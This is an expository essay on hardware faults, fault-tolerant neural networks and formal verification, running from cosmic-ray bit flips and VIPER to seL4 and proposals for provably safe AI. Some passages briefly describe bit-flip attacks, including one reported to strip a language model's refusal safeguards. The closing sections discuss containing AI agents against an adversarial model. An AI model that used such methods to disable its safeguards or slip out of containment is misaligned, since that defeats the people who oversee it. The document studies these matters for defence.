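Radiation can flip bits regardless of what a program does. Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of particles, including neutrons that reach the ground. Neutrons have no charge, so most pass through a chip, but occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus. The collision throws off charged fragments that free electrons along their path, and if a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its bit flips. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging can also flip bits. The cell is usually undamaged, so rewriting the correct value fixes the error.

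The standard reference neutron flux, measured for New York at sea level, is about 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour. It is several hundred times greater at airliner altitude. The sea-level rate is too low to test a single chip in a normal room, so researchers use particle accelerators. One hour in a beam of a million neutrons per square centimetre per second corresponds to about 32,000 years at sea level.

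To convert a beam result to normal conditions, one divides the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre. The result is the chip's cross-section, σ, and

errors per billion hours = σ × 13 × 10⁹.

As an invented example, suppose a GPU has 100 errors after exposure to 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. Its cross-section σ is then 10⁻⁸ cm², and its error rate is 130 per billion hours. A single GPU would have one error in about 880 years, but a group of 10,000 would have one every 32 days.

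Records from working machines show higher error rates, but radiation does not cause all of the errors. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber reported in 2009 that over 8 per cent of the memory modules in Google's servers had at least one correctable error a year, and they attributed most errors to permanent defects. On Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, Tiwari and colleagues (2015) counted about one double-bit error a week, or one per 3 million GPU-hours. These records are better than beam tests for estimating how often memory fails, but beam tests are better for estimating how many of those failures are due to neutrons.

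Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2019) ran three image-recognition networks on three generations of Nvidia GPUs in neutron beams. Error-correcting memory greatly reduced the number of wrong outputs, but not the number of critical ones, meaning those serious enough to matter in a safety application such as detecting objects for a car. A single fault often spread to many of the calculations running in parallel.

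The two groups of errors probably differ because they start in different places. A flip in stored data usually changes one number, which the network often tolerates and the memory can correct. A particle can also hit the circuits that calculate or distribute work. A fault there corrupts many numbers, and memory check bits don't protect against it. One particle may also flip several neighbouring memory cells, although designers reduce this problem by assigning neighbouring cells to different words.

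Checks on the calculation worked better. Checksums on matrix products, like those used for training, corrected more than 87 per cent of the critical errors. Redesigned max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch of an image, detected up to 98 per cent. An operator who wants a certificate to hold in flight or on the road therefore has to protect the arithmetic as well as the memory.

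### Stray voltages

A changing magnetic field induces a voltage in any loop of wire. The voltage equals the area of the loop multiplied by the rate at which the field through it changes. If the field through a loop of one square centimetre changes by 10 microtesla in 10 nanoseconds, the voltage is 0.1 volts, a considerable disturbance for a chip that runs on about one volt. What happens next depends on where the voltage appears:

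- On the power supply, a dip slows the transistors, so a signal may arrive after the clock tick that should have stored it. The result resembles the timing faults of ageing chips.
- On the clock line, a pulse can act as an extra tick, and the circuit stores a value before the calculation has finished.
- On the wire from a sensor, the voltage adds to the measurement. The chip then correctly processes a wrong input.

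Gaine and colleagues (2023) disturbed a small microcontroller with electromagnetic pulses and lasers while it ran image classifiers. The interference made the processor skip single instructions, and skipping certain instructions changed the network's answer. The weights in memory stayed intact, so checking their hash would not have revealed the fault.

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the signal path between a camera's sensor and its processor. Interference put coloured strips into the pictures from eight commercial camera systems. A single strip could hide an object from a detection program, or make the program report one that wasn't there, with a success rate of up to 98.5 per cent.

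A robustness certificate fails in different ways in these two experiments. After the skipped instruction, the machine no longer computes the certified function. With the camera, the certificate remains true but doesn't cover the disturbed picture, which is too far from the original. For the digit network certified to a radius of 0.3, turning one row of 28 pixels from black to white moves the image by √28, or about 5.3, nearly 18 times the radius.

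Shielding, filters on the wires and checks on the supply voltage all help. Manufacturers test equipment in fields of a set strength, commonly 10 volts per metre for industrial use. A pass supports the assumption of undisturbed operation only in fields up to that strength. Both experiments involved small devices at close range. There seems to be much less published evidence about large GPUs in metal server cases, where a distant source would have far less effect.

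### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Electrical coupling between parts of a chip is normally unwanted, but in 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, found a circuit that appeared to depend on it. His paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an evolutionary search that designed circuits on a real chip instead of in a simulator.

The chip was an FPGA, an array of logic cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading configuration bits. Thompson used a square of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It had no clock. Its cells reacted within nanoseconds, but even the faster tone took 100,000 nanoseconds per cycle.

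The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played both tones and measured the average output voltage. A configuration scored higher if this voltage differed more between the tones. The program then combined high-scoring configurations, changed a few bits at random and tested the next 50. After about 5,000 generations, the output stayed high for one tone and low for the other.

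Thompson then held individual cells at a constant value to see which ones the circuit needed. Holding many of them constant made no difference. A few had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suggested that they acted through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Removing the cells with no path to the output would have damaged the circuit, even though they are provably irrelevant in the digital model of this chip. The circuit also got worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, though about 100 more generations of evolution restored it.

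The chip was undamaged and nobody had attacked it. The search scored circuits on their measured behaviour, with no advantage for those that fitted the digital model. Designers usually avoid the problem by imposing rules, such as a common clock that gives every signal time to settle. Thompson later tested each candidate on several chips kept in different conditions, so that a circuit could not score well by relying on the properties of a single chip.

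Ordinary neural-network training offers fewer such opportunities, because the optimiser receives only digital results, which don't depend on stray coupling when the chip is healthy. In the simulation by Deutsch and colleagues, however, a network trained with a stuck bit looked accurate only while the fault was present, which may be a mild version of the same effect. Training an analogue chip on its own measured outputs would be much closer to Thompson's experiment.

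### Theorems that allow for faults

A theorem can include faults among its assumptions instead of excluding them. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui did this in *When Neurons Fail* (2017). In the simplest case, a network has one hidden layer whose units give values between 0 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of these values. If f units stop working and return 0, the output changes by at most

f · w_max,

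where w_max is the largest output weight in absolute value. With 1,000 units and weights of at most 0.001, any 50 units can fail and the output changes by no more than 0.05. With 10 units and weights of 0.1, a single failure can change it by 0.1. Spreading the work over many units with small weights therefore makes a network degrade more gradually. In deeper networks, the bound is multiplied at each further layer by that layer's width, its largest weight and the steepest slope of its activation function, so it soon becomes very loose.

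This bound holds for any choice of f failed units, including an attacker's. It requires a limit on the number of failed units and on the size of each unit's error. A unit that fails by returning 0 stays within the error limit, but one with a flipped exponent bit in a float16 weight may not, because the flip can multiply the weight by 65,536.

One can get much stronger results by assuming that faults are independent. Suppose an output is the sum of terms t₁, …, tₙ, and each term's weight independently becomes 0 with probability p. The output then has

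mean (1 − p)(t₁ + … + tₙ) and variance p(1 − p)(t₁² + … + tₙ²).

For example, 5,050 terms of 0.01 and 4,950 terms of −0.01 add up to 1. If p is 1 per cent, the output has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities, then puts the chance that the output is 0 or below at less than 10⁻¹⁵. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to deep networks in 2019. Their bound applies to wide networks in which neighbouring units behave similarly, and they also used it to train networks that tolerate more faults.

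An attacker who can remove the same number of weights, about 100, will choose positive ones. This lowers the sum from 1 to 0, and removing one more positive weight makes it negative. The probability of 10⁻¹⁵ holds only for random faults.

Taking a majority vote over three copies of a calculation reduces errors from independent faults, but someone who controls the host computer can change all three copies. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the vote can be wrong only when at least two fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million for p = 0.001.

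Other designs limit the damage from each fault. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) clip the values in selected layers to the range seen in normal operation, so a corrupted weight can no longer send an enormous number through the network. In their tests, this made networks 3 to 50 times less likely to give a wrong output after a fault. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers that represent values from −1 to just under 1 also helps, because no single flip can then change a weight by more than 1.

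Rakin, He and Fan tested such a network against deliberate flips in 2019. Their ResNet-18 stored its weights in 93 million bits and classified 69.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it to 0.1 per cent. There are about 6 × 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million, so random tests would be very unlikely to find a harmful set, even if a great many exist. Coalson and colleagues (2025) reported in *PrisonBreak* that flipping at most 25 chosen bits removed a language model's safeguards against harmful requests.

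These attackers knew the weights and could pick almost any bit, whereas Lin and colleagues had eight flips at fixed places in memory. The far higher flip rates of 2026 give an attacker many more places to choose from. The theorem assumes that faults are unrelated to the importance of the weights they hit. An attacker can violate this assumption even though GPUThor's flips were spread nearly at random over the memory, because the attacker can influence which data end up in a weak cell.

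It is reasonable to assume that bit flips caused by radiation are independent, provided that the calculation allows for one particle corrupting several values at once. If an attacker can choose up to k bits to flip, a guarantee has to cover every possible set of up to k flips. Rakin and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.1 per cent with 13 flips, so any correct guarantee for that model with k = 13 has to allow for accuracy that low.

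## From a verified design to a physical machine

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory in Malvern, set out to build a microprocessor with a proof of its correctness. It named the chip VIPER, for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. The Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors had cost lives and would do so again, and it wanted a chip whose behaviour was completely known. A 1988 advertisement promised buyers a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

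NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a company in Texas, to review this claim. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, concluded that the evidence did not support the claim and that nobody had completed the verification. Like VIPER's designers, anyone who wants to certify a trained model on real hardware must connect a statement about behaviour to a physical object through several levels of description.

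### Four descriptions of one chip

RSRE kept VIPER simple. The chip has three main registers, a program counter and a one-bit flag, and it stops when it meets an illegal instruction or an unexpected overflow. RSRE described it at four levels and planned to prove that each level correctly implements the one above.

| Level | What it describes | Link to the levels above |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The effect of one whole instruction | None needed |
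| Major state | The phases of an instruction, such as fetching it | Proved |
| Block | The main parts, such as the arithmetic unit | Proof from the top level begun but not finished |
| Gates | The individual logic gates | Simulation, with gaps |

The top level is a function, NEXT, which takes the contents of the memory and registers and returns their contents after one instruction. At the major-state level, the same instruction takes several steps through a graph of phases and then returns to the starting phase. Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, proved that the two levels agree. If the machine is in the starting phase at step n, and the instruction takes d steps, then

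state(n + d) = NEXT(state(n)).

The graph has 24 possible paths, and each needs its own proof. A procedure call, for example, takes four steps, so the proof has to show that the state after four steps is the one NEXT gives. The work took six months in the proof assistant HOL and over a million elementary inferences. It also exposed mistakes that an earlier proof by hand had missed. In one, the major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The chip didn't have this fault, because RSRE had created the major-state level only for the proof.

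Cohn then tried to connect the top level directly to the block level. Cohn derived a formula for what the blocks compute for each kind of instruction, but did not prove that the formulas match NEXT. Some matches are fairly obvious. For addition, the top level keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit result, and the block level keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit result. Other matches were much less clear, and HOL lacked the theorems about strings of bits needed to prove them. Cohn gave the formulas to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors. No other proof connects the major-state level to the levels below, so the finished proof does not support any claim about the hardware.

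RSRE checked the gates by intelligent exhaustion, a method that simulates the circuit with some inputs marked as unknown. A 20-input AND gate returns 0 if any input is 0, regardless of the others, so 21 well-chosen patterns cover all 1,048,576 combinations. This shortcut doesn't work for addition, where checking the final carry of an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, or about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the circuits that join them. It ran more than 6,000 patterns on the whole design but never proved that they covered every case. It also had to translate the block-level description by hand between the simulator's language and the proof language, with no theory connecting the two.

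The specification also had gaps. It left out resets and memory timeouts, although stopping safely after a timeout was one of VIPER's selling points. It also left out signed numbers, so a programmer could not prove that a VIPER program correctly adds two integers, even if every gate matched the specification.

Hunt had a stake in this comparison because he had designed and verified a processor, the FM8501, with a different method. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion about VIPER in 1989, and John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in the review's foreword that the proof was incomplete. Kershaw added that RSRE had since repeated the gate-level check with a better tool and confirmed a later version of the chip, except for its comparators. The advertisement used the word "proof" for a mixture of proof, simulation and inspection, but none of the gaps shows that VIPER calculated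 wrongly.

The FM8502, a successor to Hunt's chip, had the complete proof that VIPER lacked. One theorem prover checked everything from the gates to a compiler for a high-level language, using a single logic. However, when Brock and Hunt wrote, nobody had translated the gate-level design into a language that chip manufacturers use.

### A dispute over the word "proof"

MacKenzie (1991) wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. To a logician, a formal proof is a sequence of steps that a machine can check. Engineers also use the word for strong evidence, and VIPER had been through more checks than most chips of its day.

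The disagreement led to a lawsuit. Charter Technologies, a small company that sold VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 and argued that the claim of proof had misled it. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on the question.

The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more general objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea", published in September 1988. He distinguished between an algorithm, which is an abstract object like a theorem, and a program running on a machine, which causes physical events. A proof about a program starts from rules such as "ADD puts the sum of two numbers in the register". Such a rule is true by definition for an abstract machine, but only observation can support the claim that it holds for a particular chip. A proof from definitions alone therefore cannot establish how a physical machine will behave.

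Many computer scientists objected angrily, some because they thought nobody had claimed otherwise. The better reply is that a proof about a computer works like any other piece of applied mathematics, as the logician Jon Barwise argued in 1989. It supplies one premise of an argument:

1. If the machine behaves as model M describes, its results meet specification S. (Proved)
2. This machine behaves as M describes. (Supported by tests and by knowledge of how chips work)
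3. Its results therefore meet S.

The conclusion is only as certain as the second premise, but the proof covers every possible input, even when there are too many to test. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. With a gate-level proof like the FM8502's, the second premise is only a claim about gates and wires. Each gate has only a few combinations of inputs to test, although a gate that passes can still fail later.

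Fetzer's logic was right, and Kershaw accepted the point in the foreword. It justifies rejecting the 1988 advertisement, but it is a poor reason to stop proving things, since it applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge. It also doesn't explain what went wrong with VIPER, where the missing steps were mathematical and the FM8502 project had shown they were possible.

To protect against physical faults, RSRE designed the VIPER 1A so that two processors can run side by side and halt if their results differ. This detects a fault in one chip but not a design error that both share, so RSRE also paid for a second, independent design of the gates.

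### What the seL4 proofs assume

The more recent seL4 project shows how far such proofs can reach when the assumptions are public. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers proved that its C source code does what its specification requires. They later extended the proof to the binary code, the instructions that ARM and 64-bit RISC-V processors run. They also proved that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission.

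The project's list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, includes these:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, so they don't affect what the kernel does |
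| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers have found all the conditions under which memory behaves as the proof requires |
| Other devices | None that can access memory directly overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels | The model includes every route by which secrets could leak, which the developers know to be false for timing |

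The last assumption affects only the proof about secrets. The project also notes that the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory.

Some of these assumptions are easier to remove than others. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, and other groups have verified assembly code, so removing the assumptions about both is mostly a matter of labour. Proof cannot remove the assumption that the hardware works. The assumption about other devices is especially important for AI, because a graphics card normally reads and writes the host's memory directly. A computer with seL4 that runs a model would need either a verified driver for the card or an IOMMU to limit the card's access.

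The list makes the proof more useful because a reviewer can examine a few hundred lines of assembly code and the cooling system instead of the whole kernel. VIPER's customers had no such list and couldn't tell which claims they still had to check.

### Checking the compiled program

A proof about C code normally depends on the compiler, which might translate correct source code into wrong instructions. One solution is to prove the compiler correct for every program, as the FM8502 project did for its own language. seL4's developers instead check the one translation they use.

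In C, dividing the whole number −3 by 2 gives −1, because the language drops the fraction. A compiler might replace the division with a faster instruction that shifts all the bits one place to the right, which turns −3 into −2. Both methods give the same result for every positive number, so a test with only positive numbers would miss the error. An automatic checker converts both the source code and the binary into logical formulas and searches for an input that makes their results differ. Here it would find −3, or another odd negative number, and reject the binary. If the compiler's translation is correct, the checker proves that no such input exists.

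The compiler is then no longer part of the trusted base, because a compiler bug that affects the kernel causes a failed check instead of a false guarantee. The guarantee now depends on the formal model of the processor's instructions and on the checking tools. seL4's developers say that two of the four tools, the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, provide less assurance than the proof assistants.

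In principle, the same kind of check could have exposed the XLA:TPU bug that affected Claude in 2025, if there had been a precise model of the TPU's instructions and a specification of the search for the most probable tokens. Numerical code is harder to check than a kernel because compilers for AI chips deliberately change the order of additions. A checker that requires equality would reject a usable binary, so the specification has to fix one order or state how large a difference is acceptable.

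### Two proposals for provably safe AI

Some AI researchers want to extend proofs from kernels to everything a powerful AI system can do. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose using neural networks to discover useful methods, then using AI tools to rewrite these as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification, because they consider large neural networks too messy to verify. Checking a proof is easy even if finding it takes an enormous search, and they mention a proof checker of only 300 lines.

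They would also build hardware that refuses to run any program without such a proof. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Chip makers would sell only processors with safety checks, and neither the DNA machines nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a malicious AI may find it. This is correct for a digital design with finitely many states and a complete description, but less convincing for a physical device. If the axioms describe the device only roughly, a missing proof may just mean that the description is too weak, and the violation may be possible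 only in a model that doesn't match the real device. The opposite error is worse, because a property can have a proof from the axioms and still fail in a device that doesn't obey them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of this problem, since their open challenges include bounding the errors made when approximating a physical system as a computation.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes a more careful claim. Its guarantee has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where the world model is uncertain, it should allow for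 more possible effects than will occur, so that it errs on the side of caution.

They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and since then better theory has reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports their case for mathematical models, but it also shows that we should still expect some failures when using them.

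### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that either proposal can deliver strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. Engineers used a verification tool to show that software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal errors, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would still leave a failure rate of about 40 per cent.

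Dickson argues that the most serious threats are also the hardest to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Researchers at Google who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take over a million petabytes. Dickson also expects advanced AI to come too late to help much with these problems.

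One reader of the essay objected that this argument attacks a claim nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating anyone's body. The objection is fair, but this guarantee is narrower. A proof can show that the machine's program rejects every sequence on a list, but whether the list includes every dangerous sequence is a biological question that the proof can't settle.

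Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be easy to verify. The same answer applies to results about computational difficulty. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that having a system check the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so no known method solves every case quickly. That doesn't rule out quick proofs for a system designed to be easy to verify.

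Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that a proof often needs no simulation. A weight on an ideal spring illustrates this. If k is the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from its resting point, m the mass and v the speed, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With E = 1 joule and k = 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres for ever. A real spring loses energy to friction, which only makes this bound safer. But if somebody pushes the weight, the theorem no longer applies. Choosing a bound that stays true under friction is an example of the cautious modelling that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and the push is an example of what such a model can leave out.

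His other example was bridges. Engineers have reliable design rules, and a proof assistant could certify that a new design follows them, which seems achievable and useful. But the rules are reliable because of long experience with materials and earlier bridges, and the certificate adds no evidence that they are right. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about world models. Relying on one replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches the world, so it may be better to study the threats directly.

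The strongest reason for doubt is that Tegmark and Omohundro want protection from a superintelligent adversary, whereas nobody is trying to find the unusual wind that would bring down a bridge. The adversary would look for places where the model is wrong, as GPUHammer and GPUThor did with graphics memory.

Omohundro's plan is still reasonable when the property concerns a digital system, such as software that must not reveal a key. It becomes less plausible when the specification has to cover bodies, minds or societies, and Dickson's objections are hard to answer in those cases.

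### A proof that leaves the model out

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) puts the more modest version into practice. It verifies the software between the AI model and the outside world, in this case PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents, and proves nothing about the model itself. The proof shows that the framework follows its policy whatever requests the model makes. The policy allows the agent to read files only in its own folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

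The method compares the framework with a simpler abstract machine that provably obeys the policy. The two start in matching states. For every step the framework can take, the proof shows that the abstract machine has a matching step, after which their states match again. By induction, every sequence of steps in the framework has a permitted counterpart in the abstract machine. If the model outputs a request for a file outside its folder, the framework can only refuse. This holds however capable the model is and however it was trained.

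Moon and Varshney state that their theorem holds only if every effect on the outside world passes through the verified framework. It doesn't cover bugs in the Python runtime or the operating system, or hardware faults, an exclusion they compare with seL4's. They also trust the Dafny verifier and the Dafny compiler, which turns the verified code into Python. When they tested the compiled program with permitted and forbidden requests, it recorded only the permitted ones, but they didn't prove the translation correct. seL4's developers did verify this step, by checking the binary.

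The guarantee also depends on what the policy allows. If one approved tool can run any command, the proof shows only that the agent may call that tool. In some experiments, the language models that wrote the specification left out a relevant part of the system's behaviour, so a safety condition held only because it applied to nothing. All three automatic checks on the specification accepted it. VIPER's specification had a similar defect, because a chip could match it perfectly even though nobody had stated what its addition was supposed to mean.

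### From specification to stored weights

Certifying that a proved training method produced the model now in use requires six links. For each link, the table gives the strongest proof that is well known or has been discussed so far, and what currently supports the link in large-scale training.

| Link | What people have proved | Support in large-scale training |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | That one property follows from another, as with seL4's security | Human judgement |
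| Training code | Correct gradients over the real numbers | Tests |
| Compiler | A compiler for the FM8502; the binary of seL4 | Tests |
| Chip | The FM8502's design, from the gates up | Partly proof for the design, tests for each chip |
| Training run | Individual small runs, by cryptographic methods | Monitoring, spot checks and replay |
| Stored weights | Nothing about physical memory | Error correction and hashes |

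No proof can establish that a specification expresses what people want, because their wishes are not a formal object. A proof can still expose a bad specification by showing what does or doesn't follow from it. For training, a specification can describe the procedure (this code, data and random seed) or the behaviour of the finished model. The remaining links are about the procedure, so the model may behave badly even if all of them hold.

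Certigrad and TorchLean have made progress on verifying training code, although their main theorems are about exact arithmetic. For compilers, the best evidence comes from ordinary software, where CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source program. There seems to be no comparable proof for a complete compiler that produces code for large training runs.

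Chip makers already prove parts of their designs correct. After a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor became public in 1994, AMD commissioned a machine-checked proof of the division algorithm in its own K5 processor. Such a proof applies to every chip that matches the design, but it can't show that a particular chip matches it.

A proof about a design also can't show that a particular run was free of faults. Exact replay gives strong evidence of this, and a cryptographic proof is an alternative. The trainer produces a short proof that a stated procedure, applied to certain data, yields a given set of weights. A verifier can check it without repeating the training or trusting the trainer's chips. If a fault changes a result, the proof almost certainly fails. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image network with 10 million weights. Generating the proof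 took about 15 minutes per training step, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The method also requires whole-number arithmetic in place of floating point. It shows that a training run can be proved correct in principle, but it is far too slow for large language models.

The stored weights come last. A hash can tie them to the run's output, but only at the moment of the check.

Proving each link separately would still not be enough, because each proof has to start from the statement the previous one ends with. A theorem about gradients over the real numbers doesn't connect to a theorem that a compiler preserves floating-point results, unless a third theorem bounds the rounding error between them. VIPER had this problem where one language met another. The FM8502 project avoided it by using one logic throughout, but its processor was small and its arithmetic used only whole numbers.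 A common logic for training would also have to describe rounding, the order of addition on thousands of chips and the random choice of data. TorchLean has made a start on rounding by including several kinds of arithmetic.
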